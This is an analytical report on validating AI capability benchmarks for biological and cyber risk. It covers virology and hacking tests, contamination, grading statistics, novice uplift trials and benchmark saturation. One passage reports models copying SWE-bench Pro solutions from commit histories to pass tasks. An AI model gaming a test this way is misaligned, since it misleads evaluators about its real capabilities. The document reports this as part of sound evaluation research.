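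A group baseline would help to separate these explanations. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio to measure how well a group of experts does on the test (*SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, 2025). If virologists who can discuss a question usually reach the answer in the key, the key probably reflects what the field knows. If groups also do badly, the questions need to be reviewed. The grant is very small compared with the cost of building a benchmark, so a study like this could reasonably be part of the original budget.

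The virology test has no fair baseline for novices, even though a threshold like CB-1 concerns help given to people with little experience. SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer, so those same non-experts would score close to zero on the rest, however capable they were. A fair baseline would need new novices, and ideally their scores on the discarded questions too.

Zhang and colleagues used a cheaper human comparison for Cybench. They took the time the first team needed to solve each puzzle, which competitions record. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted the models' results well. In the original tests, models working without hints solved at least some of the puzzles that had taken the first team up to 11 minutes, and none that had taken longer. But the fastest team's time doesn't show how many people could solve the puzzle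 at all. The difficulty labels also don't always match models' results. Some models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) did better on "hard" puzzles than on "medium" ones.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, includes precisely specified human baselines among its design principles. For the virology test, that would mean reporting who answered, how many questions each person saw, how long they had and which tools they used. If each expert answered 20 questions, for example, a score of 22% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so a model's rank among the experts would also be uncertain.

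### Shortcuts

A model can sometimes get the right answer without the skill the question is supposed to test, for example by guessing on a multiple-choice question. The score expected from guessing depends on the question format. The virologists' 22.1% would be worse than guessing on questions with four options and one right answer, so a reader needs to know the chance score before deciding whether the experts did badly.

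Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LAB-Bench used multiple choice to make grading easier. It also gave the model the relevant figure from a scientific paper, whereas a researcher would have to find the paper and then the figure. Its successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks. Most require the model to write its own answer, and some require it to find the source. Models' accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original. Many of the tasks are new, so some of that drop must come from harder questions, and it therefore doesn't measure how much multiple choice had inflated the old scores.

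LABBench2 isolates one shortcut more cleanly by giving the model its tasks on scientific figures in three versions, with the figure alone, the whole paper, or only the question. Scores fall from each version to the next, which shows that reading a figure is only part of the skill a researcher needs. A virology team could run a similar test by removing the images from its 221 illustrated questions. If a model scored just as well without them, those questions wouldn't be testing whether it can interpret an image.

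Agents have more opportunities to cheat because they can explore the computer they work on. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. Cybench is designed to prevent a similar problem. A model proves it has solved a puzzle by producing a secret string, so the files it receives contain a dummy string, and the real one is on a separate server that the model has to break into.

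### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from CSAW, the student hacking contest, where a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, held after its training cutoff. Harder puzzles could explain some of the difference, but a fall to zero strongly suggests that the model's training data included the 2022 puzzles.

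OpenAI began to suspect that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. To check, it had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Another model rated how much they revealed, and people checked the strongest cases. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

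The simplest protection is to keep the questions private. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems and normally reports scores on the rest. SecureBio keeps its virology questions off the open web. Cybench is entirely public, including the solutions, and the competitions its puzzles came from had already published detailed explanations of them. Cybench reduced the risk by using recent puzzles, but that worked only for models trained before the puzzles came out. A new model's high score could partly reflect memorised solutions, though a low score is still informative.

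OpenAI recommends putting published benchmarks behind a password and including a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for when they filter their training data. Both measures depend on the developer's cooperation. To check for itself whether a model has trained on the benchmark, a team can write new questions every year to the same standard and compare scores on the old and new sets. Unless the difference is large, detecting it takes many new questions.

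### Grading

Cybench has almost no grading problem because a program checks whether the model produced the secret string. LABBench2 uses more complex programs for tasks with many valid solutions. For some molecular biology tasks, the program simulates the experiment and checks whether the model's design would work. These graders apply the same rule every time, though the audits of coding benchmarks show that the rule can be wrong.

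The bacterial benchmark has no such rule. In a pilot, 15 specialists in microbiology, biological weapons and covert operations rated an AI model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. Each specialist rated 200 to 400 of the 942 answers, which works out at roughly three to six ratings per answer. The work also depended on new software, and one of the two rating tools had a bug that skipped some prompts.

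Of these scales, accuracy should be more reliable than "likelihood of acceptance", because a microbiologist can judge whether an answer is accurate but has to guess how somebody else would react to it. Ackerman and colleagues also removed answers that made no sense, including a few in which the model had mistaken the bacterium Brucella for Brussels sprouts. That was reasonable in a trial of the rating system, but in a capability evaluation such answers are failures, and leaving them out would make the model look better than it is.

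A team can measure how far its graders agree by collecting several ratings per answer. The raw rate of agreement can overstate how reliable the graders are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two graders each pass 85% of answers at random, they will agree on about 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two graders who each pass 85% of answers agree on 90% of them, their kappa is (0.9 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

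Accepting wrong answers by mistake inflates low scores the most, because a low-scoring model gives more wrong answers. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly and the grader accepts one in twenty of its wrong answers, its score rises to 24%. On the virology test, that error would move the model from just below the experts' average to just above it.

Human grading is slow as well as expensive. *ABC-Bench*'s principles include scoring that is objective and quick enough to keep up with new models. A developer with a week to test a model would struggle to organise thousands of expert ratings, so the bacterial benchmark is better suited to an occasional thorough study than to testing every release. Automated grading, once checked against expert ratings, could speed this up.

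### Elicitation effort

Validation should also show how much a score depends on the way evaluators run the test. Zhang and colleagues tried two models on Cybench with four different sets of tools and prompts. With the basic set, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the puzzles in one attempt and 17.5% in three. A more flexible way of typing commands cut its three-attempt score to 10% but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5% to 20%. The researchers concluded that the best set-up depends on the model. They may be right, but Claude solved only one more puzzle, since each is worth 2.5 percentage points.

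Technical settings can matter just as much. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned empty answers under the output limit used for the other models, so the Cybench team had to raise that model's limit about sixteenfold. If nobody had read the output, the empty answers would have counted as evidence that the model couldn't hack.

The number of attempts also has a large effect on the score. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle each time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Counting the best of ten is fair for hacking, where an attacker knows at once whether the attack worked. It is less fair for laboratory advice, because a novice with ten different answers can't easily tell which one is correct.

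*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 technical report, found leading models already close to one of its thresholds in tests with little elicitation, and warned that they might have passed it with more effort. A result like that can't rule a capability out. Before using a benchmark near a threshold, a team should run it with at least two levels of elicitation effort and see whether the conclusion changes.

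### How precise a score is

Even a benchmark with perfect questions gives an imprecise score, because its questions are only a sample of those the team could have asked. If a model gets 40% on 322 independent right-or-wrong virology questions, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 322), or about 2.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 34.6% to 45.4%. Averaging repeated runs of the same questions reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from asking only 322 questions.

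A developer might set its threshold at the expert average of 22.1%. A model's whole confidence interval would be below that threshold only if it answered at most 57 of the 322 questions correctly, and above it only if it answered at least 87 correctly. Any score from 58 to 86, or about 18% to 27%, would be inconclusive. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, far outside this range, so chance is not a serious objection to the claim that it beat the experts' average. The doubts about the answer key and the human baseline are much more important.

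The experts' average has a margin of error too. If its standard error were 3 points (an invented figure), the standard error of the difference between the experts and a model scoring near their level would be √(2.3² + 3²), or 3.8 points. The model's score would then have to differ from theirs by more than 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Doubling the number of questions would lower that threshold only slightly unless the team also recruited more experts.

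The questions may not be independent either. The 322 came from 68 writers, about 4.7 each, and a model that gets one of a writer's questions right may be more likely to get the others right. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the average number of questions per writer and *r* is the correlation between questions by the same writer. If *r* is 0.1, also an invented figure, the margin at 40% grows from 5.4 to about 6.3 points.

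Using only some of the questions reduces precision further. By November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, described the virology test as having 279 questions, 172 of which needed images. Reflection omitted those from a text-only run, which left 107. A score of 40% on 107 questions has a margin of error of about 9.3 percentage points. The score also isn't comparable with the experts' 22.1%, which came from a different set of questions.

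Cybench is far less precise than the full virology test because it has only 40 tasks. A score of 40% has a standard error of 7.7 points and an interval from about 25% to 55%. If a developer also set a threshold of 22.1% for Cybench, any result from 5 to 14 solved tasks, or 12.5% to 35%, would be inconclusive. The formula is only approximate for so few tasks, so a careful evaluator would use an exact method.

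People nonetheless rank models on differences of this size. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a Cybench score of 25% for its own model and 17–27% for comparable ones, all with ten attempts. With 40 puzzles, the margin of error on a 25% score is about 13 points, which covers the whole group. The report places its model below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a difference of about one puzzle. Comparing models puzzle by puzzle on the same test usually gives a narrower margin than comparing their totals, but a one-puzzle difference is weak evidence under any method.

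An imprecise benchmark is still useful to a developer when the result is extreme. But a funder that wants to know whether a model is just above or just below a threshold needs hundreds of tasks. Before paying for those tasks, the funder should ask applicants to calculate which range of scores would be inconclusive.

### General skill or a named threshold

A benchmark can pass all these checks and still measure something other than the danger a safety framework describes. The table shows how far the benchmarks in this section are from a framework's threshold.

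| Benchmark | Size | Scoring | What it measures | Link to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions | Fixed or open-ended answers | Practical virology troubleshooting | One stage of making a biological weapon |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | 1,010 prompts | Expert ratings | Help with the steps of a bacterial attack | Closest, though limited to bacteria |
| LABBench2 | Over 1,900 tasks | Mostly open-ended answers and programs | General biology research | Indirect |
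| Cybench | 40 puzzles | Exact match | Contest hacking | A precursor of serious cyberattack |
| FrontierMath | 338 problems after correction | Program checks the answer | Mathematics | None |
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | 500 tasks; 731 public tasks | Software tests | General programming | Indirect, through AI research |

FrontierMath and the two SWE-bench sets are evidence of how easily benchmarks go wrong, but they don't show that biology benchmarks have the same error rates. Coding scores still have some relevance to safety frameworks, since OpenAI says tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework.

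The three public biology benchmarks that developers used most in mid-2025 were the virology test, LAB-Bench and WMDP, a quiz on hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg thought the virology test was much more informative about weapons than the other two. It tests tacit knowledge of methods relevant to dangerous viruses, but SecureBio says it doesn't measure hazard directly, because scientists use all of the methods every day for beneficial work.

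The test also leaves out physical skill, so researchers have turned to trials in real laboratories. Ho and Berg add that a weapon-maker needs a well-equipped laboratory, and that developers' evaluations barely test whether a model could help someone get access to one. Another objection is that only someone who already knows a lot of virology could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that manuals and the same AI models can take a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that the test covers what happens after that.

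*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, shows developers how to disclose what a test leaves out. Its sample text describes the feared attacker as a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. It then states which part of that threat a virology benchmark covers, and notes that the questions don't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. A few sentences like these would let readers see that a benchmark measures troubleshooting before they encounter headlines that present the score as a measure of how close a model is to building a weapon.

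## Testing whether benchmark scores mean real help to people

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold for biology both concern the help a model gives a person with little training, but a benchmark tests only the model. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anyone who relies on those scores has to assume that a model good at virology questions can also help a beginner complete an experiment. Funders pay for uplift studies to test that assumption.

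### How an uplift study works

The strongest kind of uplift study is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to do the same tasks with or without AI models. The two groups should then be similar at the start, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the models. A common measure is the risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without them. A ratio of 1 means the models made no difference, and 2 means they doubled the success rate.

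The researchers have to decide who counts as a novice, what the control group may use, how much time participants get and whether the models' safeguards are on. Task difficulty matters just as much. If most people succeed without a model, a model can't raise the success rate much, and if almost nobody in either group succeeds, there are too few successes to compare.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the evaluation of advanced AI as a field with "virtually no established standards of best practice". Organisations also define uplift differently. The research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance, while Britain's AI Security Institute is concerned with bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. The firm Signature Science took part in interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies in biosecurity, cybersecurity,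 education and labour. The interviewees described models that change quickly, users whose skills differ and change, and control groups that are hard to keep away from AI.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions.

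The tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials that participants could not combine into anything dangerous. Participants began by learning to measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Last, they measured an amount of RNA. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked.

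Both groups could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The 77 people in the model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

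The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The table combines the risk ratios from the paper with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
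| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the model group did significantly better at keeping cells alive (79.7% succeeded, compared with 62.5%). However, the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one such result is less surprising.

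The researchers also tracked how far people got within each task. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. Someone who gets stuck early can't complete the later steps, though, so one early advantage can show up several times in that count. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and make progress even when they didn't finish.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help would multiply the success rate on a typical similar task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Fewer people in the model group completed the core sequence, but the same method gives a ratio of 1.32 for that sequence because it also uses the results for individual tasks. Pooling is a sensible way to use sparse data, but the researchers turned to it after seeing how few people had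 finished, so these estimates are weaker evidence than a positive result on the registered outcome would have been.

### The funders and the publication review

This is almost certainly the laboratory study that the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio announced in 2025. The announcement didn't name the research team, but it described the same design, and the paper lists grants from both organisations and from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

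The Frontier Model Forum had said that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings, and that this review would determine whether and when they were released. According to Hong and colleagues, the board advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The acknowledgements list ten board members, including one representative each from the Forum and Sentinel Bio. The funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

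Such a review can keep dangerous details out of print. But the Forum's founders include the companies whose models were in the trial, so an industry body had a say in releasing a study of its own members' products. The paper came out about six months after the last session, and there is no sign that the board delayed or changed it. A funder could avoid this concern by keeping its own staff off the board and publishing the permitted grounds for delay before the trial starts.

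### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% without models and 27% with them. In the trial, the model group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the group without models, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. A gain of 15 points or more is therefore very unlikely for novices working under these conditions with these models.

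The trial could easily have missed a smaller gain. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the chance would have been 73%. With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant on the test they used. Two more completions in the model group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

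A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A cheaper option is to choose tasks that more people can finish, or to give them longer. The researchers ran a pilot, but the later tasks still turned out much harder than they expected and the cell task much easier, so they suggest larger pilots next time. A funder could also ask for the main outcome to be progress through the steps, which gives some information about every participant.

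Whether the missing information matters depends on how much help counts as significant, and CB-1 includes no number for this. If a developer counts doubling a novice's chances as significant, this trial can't rule out the capability, even for models from mid-2025. The trial is more reassuring for a developer that would act only on a fivefold increase. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold result in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

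The trial also left out some of the work. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never joined the separate tasks into one project. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that people may read a negative result as "no risk" when the study's design couldn't detect the risk.

### A small pilot and a computer-based study

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had suggested that AI helped more, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

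On the first attempt, three of the five participants with o1 finished the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five without. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without, but the final chemical test confirmed the protein for only three and two, respectively. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what novices could do alone.

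It is more useful as a record of what goes wrong. In an earlier version, volunteers used a model that could see and talk, and it frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Romero-Severson and colleagues would rather studies explain how models help than aim for statistical significance. That would help someone design safeguards, but a developer deciding on a threshold still needs to know how much the models help. Their suggestion of letting participants attempt each stage even after failing the one before is easier to accept. In the larger trial, nobody could start producing a virus until they had kept cells alive, so fewer people got to try.

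Studies of computer-based tasks have found much bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

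However, models working alone often did better than novices using them. A novice could therefore have scored well just by copying the model's answer, which isn't possible in hands-on lab work such as cell culture. The sample was also narrower than it looks, because only ten people worked on six of the eight benchmarks. In addition, a few participants found some of the questions online.

The table puts these results beside o3's virology score. Apart from o1 in the pilot, the models are from the same generation.

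| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | o3 alone and expert virologists | 43.8% and 22.1% correct |
| Computer-based study | Novices with and without models | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Laboratory trial, typical task | Novices with and without models | 1.42 times the success rate (pooled estimate) |
| Laboratory trial, core sequence | Novices with and without models | 0.79 times the success rate |
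| Los Alamos pilot, first attempt | Novices with and without o1 | 3 of 5 and 1 of 5 finished |

### Why the results differ

The gap may mean that benchmarks overstate the danger, because a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, models frequently gave people incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from a video than from text.

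Participants' opinions are consistent with this. Between the second week and the eighth, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

The other explanation is that the trial was too small, its models are now old, and the participants didn't use them as well as they could have. Of the participants with models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment could help them work out what had gone wrong. A determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks learning to use a model, or use software that someone later builds around it. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, makes this point in a post for METR (2026) and notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

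Participants who used models more were not significantly better at keeping cells alive, which is some evidence against blaming the participants. But the researchers measured use by the amount of text, and someone can exchange a lot of text with a model without asking good questions.

The two explanations are compatible. The trial is good evidence that, in mid-2025, models that could outscore virologists did not turn novices into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out that the models helped, and the results for individual steps suggest that they helped a little. It can't show how much a model released a year later would help.

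### Using benchmarks in place of repeat trials

A developer can't run an eight-week trial in the few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio proposes using each trial to find benchmarks that predict the trial's results, and calls these benchmarks "correlates of uplift". The term comes from vaccine research, where scientists use measurements such as antibody levels to estimate protection without waiting to see who falls ill.

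The researchers would record what participants asked, what the models answered and where each person failed. They would then look for benchmark tasks that test the same difficulties, or write new ones. In the trial, for example, models recommended the wrong pieces of DNA, so a benchmark could test whether a model chooses correctly from the same list. If the models that helped people most in the laboratory also did best on these tasks, evaluators could run the tasks on every new model at a small fraction of the cost of a trial.

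SecureBio sells licences for its benchmarks, so it has a financial interest in the idea of building benchmarks from large trials. But Romero-Severson and colleagues, who work at a national laboratory, also recommend it. Active Site has much of the necessary material, because it logged participants' searches and conversations with models.

A single trial can't establish that a benchmark predicts uplift, because that takes results from several models of different strengths. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely between models, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of o3 from that of Claude. A future trial could assign different models to different groups. Even a proven link between benchmark scores and uplift might not last. A new model that chooses the right DNA would get people past that step, but they might then fail at the next one for a reason the benchmark doesn't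 cover.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives a figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so a trial isn't always more expensive than a benchmark. But evaluators can rerun a benchmark cheaply on the next model. The largest grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round, $600,000, would have covered less than a third of the trial.

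Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. He suggests running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. Most of the costs are fixed, he says, so adding another model is straightforward, although each extra group would need enough people for a useful comparison.

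His schedule depends on being able to undo a release. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards, but it can't do that for a model people have already downloaded.

Trials of novices following established methods also can't test for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams developing new weapons. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies with experts now because these studies will be harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research could be dangerous.

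No published laboratory trial has yet tested models released in 2026, and the main laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year old. A finding that a model gives little dangerous help goes out of date faster than a finding that it gives a lot, because later models will probably give at least as much. Active Site intends to repeat its study and is considering testing other groups, such as PhD students, and other skills, such as chemical synthesis.

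## How quickly funded benchmarks go out of date

Rerunning a benchmark on a new model costs far less than running a laboratory trial, but evaluators learn little from a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule out a dangerous capability. A benchmark used to test for a capability threshold can saturate long before any model gets full marks.

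According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), people with PhDs score 38% on the institute's private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best were about 60% above it, or roughly 61% correct. The questions can still separate strong models from weaker ones, but a developer can no longer use them to show that a leading model knows less biology than someone with a PhD.

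A high score doesn't show that a model has a capability if the benchmark tests only precursors of it, as Cybench does. Coefficient Giving has a similar reservation about LAB-Bench, which covers skills such as designing protocols and reading tables and figures. If a model solves every task in such a benchmark, its developer loses one reason to think the model is safe and needs other evidence to decide whether it is.

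Saturation is more useful when a benchmark's tasks closely resemble the dangerous work, because a near-perfect score then shows that a model can do that work. A funder should therefore consider what a top score would prove as well as how long the benchmark will last.

### How fast scores have risen

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the gap could easily be due to chance. They count a benchmark as saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold.

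The finding that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The study's formula uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 322-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. This formula gives a high saturation index of 0.72, while the usual one gives a very low 0.003. Switching formulas barely changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

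On the same index, 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI released it in November 2024, and by early 2025 OpenAI was reporting 25% for o3. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems, on which the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%.

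The biology benchmarks soon became much less useful for showing that models performed worse than people. By the time of Coefficient Giving's 2025 call, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. The Virology Capabilities Test was finished in early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but a model released in February 2024 beat the median expert on it. The test was therefore completed about a year too late to show that the best models were worse than virologists. It could still distinguish between models, since o3 scored only 43.8%.

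In the original 2024 tests of Cybench, the best models solved about a fifth of the puzzles. The AI Security Institute found that models completed just over 10% of its own apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

### Where METR's measurements stop

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, or estimate the time if they have no reliable human result, then fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

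METR needs longer tasks to measure longer time horizons. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable" with its current tasks. The best models had reached the larger suite's limit in a little over three months.

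Some of METR's tasks are in cybersecurity, and the hardest Cybench puzzle took the first human team to solve it just under 25 hours. A model near METR's limit would probably solve all but a few of the Cybench puzzles.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the new tasks that depend on judgement than on coding.

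### What happens while a grant is in progress

The AI Safety Fund opened its biosecurity call on 18 November 2024 and accepted proposals until 20 January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum announced the grantees on 11 December 2025. A team that started work that day and used the full year allowed would finish about 25 months after the call opened.

Some teams may have started earlier. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in December that the grantees "have received" more than $5 million, which suggests that at least some of the money had already been paid. The announcement gives no award dates, however.

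*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found that the length of tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, task length would grow about 76-fold in 25 months (2^(25/4)).

| Schedule | Months | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
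|---|---|---|---|
| Call opens to finished test, with work starting at the announcement | 25 | 76-fold | 12-fold |
| The same, with awards eight weeks after the deadline | 16 | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| One year of building only | 12 | 8-fold | 3-fold |

Suppose the best model could do half-hour tasks when the call opened (an invented figure), and a team proposed a benchmark of eight-hour tasks. At the slower rate, models could do six-hour tasks by the time the benchmark was ready, and the benchmark would still be difficult for them. At the faster rate, they could do 38-hour tasks, and the benchmark would be far too easy.

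These numbers are very sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tested. But changing a four-month doubling time by 10% either way gives growth between 51-fold and 123-fold over 25 months. The reanalysis also could not test whether METR had used stronger people to set the times for its harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

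The horizons are less certain than the trend. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

The trend is also weak evidence about biology, since METR's tasks mostly involve software and research. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for its usual tasks. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, so the growth rate may carry over better than the horizon itself, but the rate also varies. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. At that rate, the length would grow about ninefold in 25 months.

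METR's usual tasks are also tidier than real work. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks with automatic scoring greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on the current level of ability, estimating that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Those tasks are far shorter than 16 hours, although the success rate had doubled from 23% in March.

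This arithmetic suggests that a team applying for a year-long grant should design its benchmark for much stronger models than those it can test while writing its proposal. It does not predict a score on a virology quiz, which has no task length.

### Harder tasks and better scoring

Harder tasks keep a benchmark useful for longer, but the cost rises with the length of the task. Coefficient Giving asked for tasks that take experts days or more, and METR and Epoch AI have both added harder material to existing tests. At the METR rates used earlier, 30 tasks of 20 hours, each with three human attempts, would cost $360,000 to $630,000, while 30 tasks of 80 hours would cost about $1.4 million to $2.5 million. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, the longer tasks would add over $1 million to the cost and keep the benchmark useful for only another eight months.

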